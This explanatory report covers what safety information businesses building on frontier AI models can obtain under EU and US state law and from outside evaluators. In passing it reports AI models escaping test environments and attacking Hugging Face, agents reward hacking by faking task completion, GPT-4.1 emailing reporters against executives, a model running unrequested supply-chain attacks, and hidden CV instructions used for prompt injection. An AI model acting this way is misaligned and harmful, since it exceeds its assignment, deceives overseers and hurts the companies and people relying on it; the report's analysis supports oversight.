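Most large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

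According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency and copyright rules.

The Transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which has a tick box for each type of recipient beside every item. The table shows some of the items.

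| Information about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed its data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes |
| Main stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data, such as abuse images | Yes | Yes | No |
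| Measures to address bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

The form has no row for safety test results, regardless of who receives it. A builder can learn from it how large an input the model accepts, but not how often the model follows instructions hidden in that input.

The chapter also commits signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) to answering a builder's request for further information if the builder needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for its product, or to comply with the Act. This commitment may be more useful to builders than the form. Signatories must normally reply within 14 days, though they may still protect trade secrets, and they must publish contact details for such requests.

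The bank could use this to ask Anthropic in which settings Opus 5.5 had become more likely to follow malicious instructions. The question is narrow and concerns a known limitation, and Anthropic could give a useful answer without revealing the attacks. But the bank knows to ask only because Anthropic mentioned the problem in its system card. A company that had never heard of GPT-5.6's overreach would have had no reason to ask OpenAI about it.

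Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer sends its safety results to the AI Office rather than to the companies that build on its model. The results go in a model report that explains how the developer assessed the model's systemic risks, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and it may remove sensitive material.

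The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected to this arrangement when the code was in its third draft. It argued that if risk documents go only to the AI Office, builders can't see what developers have decided, which creates uncertainty and may discourage companies from using the models. Under the final code, the full reports still go to the AI Office.

The gap is smaller in practice than in law for the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because these companies publish long system cards anyway. The law matters more when a developer publishes late, or publishes as little as xAI did about Grok 4 in the summer of 2025.

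### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but so far it has mostly asked questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned model safety and security, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série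 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission didn't name the recipients.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies that build on these models lack the Commission's legal right to incident reports, so they can hardly expect to hear about incidents sooner.

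Some newspapers have called these inquiries an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

The outcome of any proceedings may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

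That is a broad reading, and the companies may well challenge it, but it might not be needed for every model involved. OpenAI started selling GPT-5.6 Sol two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, although the agents in the attack ran with reduced safeguards. The lawyers' objection is stronger for the prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The Commission and the press have described the requests as covering what developers do about safety and copyright and what they tell the authorities. None of these accounts mentions a question about whether builders have received their documents.

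Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission if they believe its developer has broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they count as downstream providers and to supply evidence where they can. The Commission keeps complaints confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones. It promises to examine the information it receives but doesn't promise to obtain missing documents. A small company might also hesitate to report a supplier its product depends on.

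### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws mainly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

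California's law requires developers to publish a summary of test results by release day, which is not on the EU's own list of what developers must pass on. European builders can read that summary too. If the law had been in force in July 2025, xAI could hardly have waited six weeks to publish its card for Grok 4.

The report only has to cover catastrophic risk, which California defines using the casualty and damage thresholds that xAI copied into its own framework. An agent that sends payments to the wrong people would fall well below those thresholds. Developers may also redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Companies that build on the models have no right to ask for more, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

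Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI had to report that attack under this law. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries once a year. These will be too late and too general to help a company decide whether to pause its agent.

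New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and likewise requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Builders will be able to read what developers publish, but the law gives them no right to any other information.

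Neither law requires an independent audit, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside auditors. An audit can show whether a developer kept its promises, which self-reporting can't. However, it doesn't by itself entitle customers to any information. The bank would benefit only if it could read the findings and the auditor had examined something that affects the bank's product.

### A hiring tool on a rented model

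Suppose a small firm in Lyon uses a developer's model through an API to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then sells it to employers. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk systems, and the firm, not the model's developer, is the provider of this one. The EU has postponed the firm's main duties under the Act until 2 December 2027.

By then, the firm must have a system for managing risks. It must keep logs, make human oversight possible, write instructions for employers, and show that the tool is accurate, robust and secure. It must also assess whether the tool conforms to the Act, register it, and monitor it after sale. The technical file alone takes substantial work. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must cover the tool's purpose, version and interaction with other software, including other AI systems, along with testing, known limitations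 and possible discrimination.

The firm can do some of this without the developer's help. To test for discrimination, for example, it could write 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one candidate has a French name and the other a North African name. If names made no difference, each group should come out ahead in about 1,000 pairs. A result of 1,100 to 900 would be very unlikely by chance, so the firm would know it had a problem.

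The firm wouldn't know where the problem came from or whether the developer's next version would make it worse. The table shows what the firm can find out by itself and what it would need to ask the developer.

| The firm's duty | What it can test itself | What it needs from the developer | Is this on the builders' list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the tool in its technical file | How its own software uses the model | The model's architecture, inputs and outputs | Yes |
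| Reduce discrimination | Whether names or ages change the ranking | What the developer did about bias in training, and what its tests found | No |
| Show that the tool is robust | Whether the same application gets the same rank twice | Known weaknesses, such as worse behaviour at some reasoning settings | Not by name |
| Protect the tool from attack | Whether it obeys white text in a CV that says "rank me first" | How often hidden instructions succeed after repeated attempts | Not by name |
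| Monitor the tool after sale | Whether rankings drift over time | What has changed in each new version of the model | Only for the items already on the list |

In its row on discrimination, the form designates the description of bias measures for the authorities, so a company that must prevent discrimination in hiring has to request it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have promised to answer such requests from their customers within 14 days, but xAI has not.

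Because its tool is high-risk, the firm also has a right that the bank might not have for its card-blocking agent. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. This right is stronger than anything in Annex XII, and it could cover the results of bias tests. But a ten-person firm will find it hard to negotiate special terms with OpenAI and may receive the same standard contract as everyone else.

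The firm could become the model's provider by retraining it heavily, but not by writing prompts for it. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used for the original training, far more than a small firm is likely to use. Even then, under the code, its documentation duties would cover only its own changes.

### Who should carry the duties

One view is that the law should put most duties on the model's developer, which has the money, the virologists and the ability to retrain the model. A repair to the model reaches every product built on it, and having thousands of builders repeat the same work would be wasteful and, in the case of weapons tests, dangerous. But the developer can't test a product that doesn't exist yet. A model may treat names fairly in a general test and still discriminate once the Lyon firm tells it to favour candidates with "no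 gaps in employment", which would count against many mothers. A developer held responsible for every such use might forbid hiring tools, or serve only large customers that it could supervise.

The case for putting duties on builders is that they control parts of the product. The Lyon firm chose the ranking criteria and can test their effects, as FoloToy could have tested its bear. Builders also set their products' permissions. But they can't look inside a developer's model or retrain its safety behaviour, and the developer may change the model while the product is on sale. Holding the Lyon firm responsible for a fault that OpenAI knew about and didn't mention would be unfair, and would do little to improve safety, since the firm couldn't have fixed the fault in the model.

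A law can instead require developers to give builders information, as the AI Act tries to do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the documentation duty as a way for builders to understand a model and meet their own obligations. The best argument against relying on disclosure is Kumma, which failed in long conversations despite OpenAI's public warning about them. A disclosure can make things worse if the developer treats it as the end of its responsibility and the builder doesn't read it.

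Which company should test for a risk depends on the risk. The developer should test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because no hiring firm or bank could, and the danger doesn't depend much on whose product the model is in. The builder should test for unfair ranking criteria. Prompt injection and overreach need both companies, since the developer can measure how often a model misbehaves and the builder decides what the model can access when it does. Missing information does the most damage in these last two cases, and Annex XII doesn't mention them.

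The EU could add them without a new law, because Article 53(6) allows the Commission to amend Annex XII as the technology develops. The Commission could require developers to tell builders how a new model compares with its predecessor on prompt injection, unauthorised actions and false reports about its own work, with the test conditions beside each number. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of this in their system cards, so complying would take them little extra work. Developers would also find it harder to replace the numbers with a general warning that the model may make mistakes.

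## Safety tests by outsiders that builders can read

Rival developers, security companies and governments also test these models, and some publish results that the bank can use alongside the developer's own. These tests are most useful to a builder when one tester gives the same tasks to several companies' models.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. They used the public API, so they tested something close to what builders buy, although each had relaxed some of its external filters for the other.

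Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. One copy of Claude held long simulated conversations with each model, trying to bring out bad behaviour, and another scored the results (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. They gave detailed help with drugs, bombs and attacks on sporting events when the system prompt encouraged it, often after a simple request.

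One test conversation, about investments, would have been relevant to the bank. In it, a simulated wealth manager wanted higher fees from a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income and disliked volatility. GPT-4.1 moved 55% of her money into shares and similar assets, including crypto, and another 30% into alternatives such as hedge funds. It calculated that the firm's annual fees would rise from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%.

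OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming. They obeyed the system message better than any other model when a user tried to talk them out of it, which matters to any company that writes its own system messages. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the hallucination tests, they refused up to 70% of the questions, and their accuracy was still low on those they answered.

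Each company tested something the other had given less attention. OpenAI's tests showed how much avoiding errors reduced Claude's usefulness. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing, one of the less conventional subjects OpenAI was glad to see included. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives tried to stop it from correcting this, it emailed reporters. A builder might sympathise with that response but still not want an agent that can contact the press.

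The results were dated when they came out, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5. Anthropic also used a text-only method for tool calls that it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this method in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues believe that many API customers work in a similar way, so the errors may be useful to know about.

The two companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic expected joint tests to remain a small part of its work because they take so much organising. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran its own simulations of harmful agent behaviour on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. Builders have more reason to be careful with results like these because Anthropic is comparing its own products with its competitors'.

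### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, is a public website with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each covering one model. Gray Swan, the security company behind one of the prompt injection tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, writes the benchmarks and keeps the questions private. Many of its attacks come from public contests where people try to break anonymous models for prize money.

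A lower score is better on all the main tests, but the percentages measure different things. For biological and chemical weapons, the score is the chance that a jailbreak works in a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% on biology and Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2%, but an attacker who kept trying would succeed more often. For reward hacking, the score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. For example, if the bank told an agent to clear a backlog of complaints, the agent might mark them all as resolved without answering any.

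Gray Swan has put 20 models through the reward-hacking test. The table shows seven of them.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

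Gray Swan's home page gives the results for the OpenAI models, Neon and Hydrogen. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch, gives the results for the other three. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, has the same numbers.

Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash is unfair to Google, because Astra is OpenAI's flagship and Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. Google's newer models cheated far less. But price doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-6.2 Sol is also a cheaper model and cheated in only 1.1% of runs. Grok 4.7 isn't from a cheaper line, yet it cheated in half its runs, which its record scores for blocking dangerous requests gave no reason to expect.

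A low average can include a high rate of cheating in one scenario. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A builder whose product resembled that scenario would see much more cheating than the average implies.

Rates also depend heavily on how testers design the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that warns about advanced AI, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test. Opus 5.5 may well be more honest than Opus 4.6, but the two tests are too different to show by how much. The very low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra should also be read with caution, because that model recognises when it is being tested more often than its predecessor did. The models' ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages,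 particularly where gaps are as wide as the one between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

Google does much better on prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, Gray Swan's attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Gray Swan's test supplies the success rate for repeated attacks that Google left out of Argon's model card. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that hosts an open model itself has to add its own protections, and Nemotron would need strong ones.

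### Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan earns money from some of the companies it grades. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and announces a $40 million investment. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, a post by Madrona, one of the investors, adds Amazon and Google DeepMind. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, AI labs helped offer the prize money for a $300,000 contest in October. Alarming results are good for Gray Swan's business because it sells tools that attack models and tools that block attacks.

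Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI's flagship model came first in the reward-hacking test.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't appear to favour customers or partners. Google's Flash model had one of the worst reward-hacking scores, and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks. However, developers who buy Gray Swan's attack tools could train their models against similar attacks. Those models might then do better on the tracker than against a criminal using different methods, even though keeping the questions private prevents memorisation.

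### The UK institute's test of Astra

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in a simulation, against targets outside its assignment. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software the victim relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

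OpenAI's card had given almost the opposite impression, because in its decoy test Sol often attacked the outside target and Astra never did. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so it reflects skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have started some attacks it couldn't finish. But a builder who read only the card would have thought Astra had nearly stopped attacking things outside its assignment.

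The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and Astra may have detected that the targets weren't real. The bank's agent would run with OpenAI's standard safeguards and its task wouldn't require hacking, so 29.2% is not an estimate of the bank's risk. The finding still matters to builders because classifiers block only what they detect, and the model may still try to go beyond its task. A company that lets Astra install software or change shared code should restrict which systems it can reach.

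### Grades for the developers' own testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades predate Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.6. The risk assessment grade covers uplift trials with people, outside testing, bug bounties, and tests of dangerous capabilities, including how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's full ability.

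| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | F |

OpenAI came first in risk assessment, with the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider variety of outsiders. According to the index, xAI's testing has "gaping holes", including no results on AI research ability, and the company has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI was the only one of the four that didn't answer the institute's survey, so the panel may have missed its unpublished work.

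A table in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition shows that test coverage was uneven in 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not chemical ones. xAI tested Grok 4 for both, but reported nothing on AI research.

The grades depend on how much weight each reviewer chose to give the evidence, and the institute publishes only the averages. The grades are also too broad to help a builder choose between two models. The bank could use them to judge how far to trust a reassuring result in a system card, since that result is better evidence if the company tests thoroughly.

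### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
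|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
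| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Depending on the assignment, assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is far more than outside testers usually get. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a repost on HeadTopics. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

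Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But METR's October proposal supports the objection. METR wrote that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

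Assessors also need time. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, on terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms give Apollo more freedom than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6.

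Builders will therefore be able to read at least some of the results, but perhaps not until spring 2027. The first assessments concentrate on training and on OpenAI's internal use of its models. They could show whether OpenAI would notice a model secretly working against it, but they won't measure how often the bank's agent would block the wrong card.

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two other companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at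 OpenAI show the danger of self-policing. If employees fear for their jobs, an auditor may learn less from them.

The accord, as reported, doesn't promise customers a copy of the auditor's findings. If the auditor reports only to the board committee, builders may learn only what the company chooses to publish. A large customer could ask for the audit report before signing a contract, as many already do with a supplier's SOC 2 report on data security.
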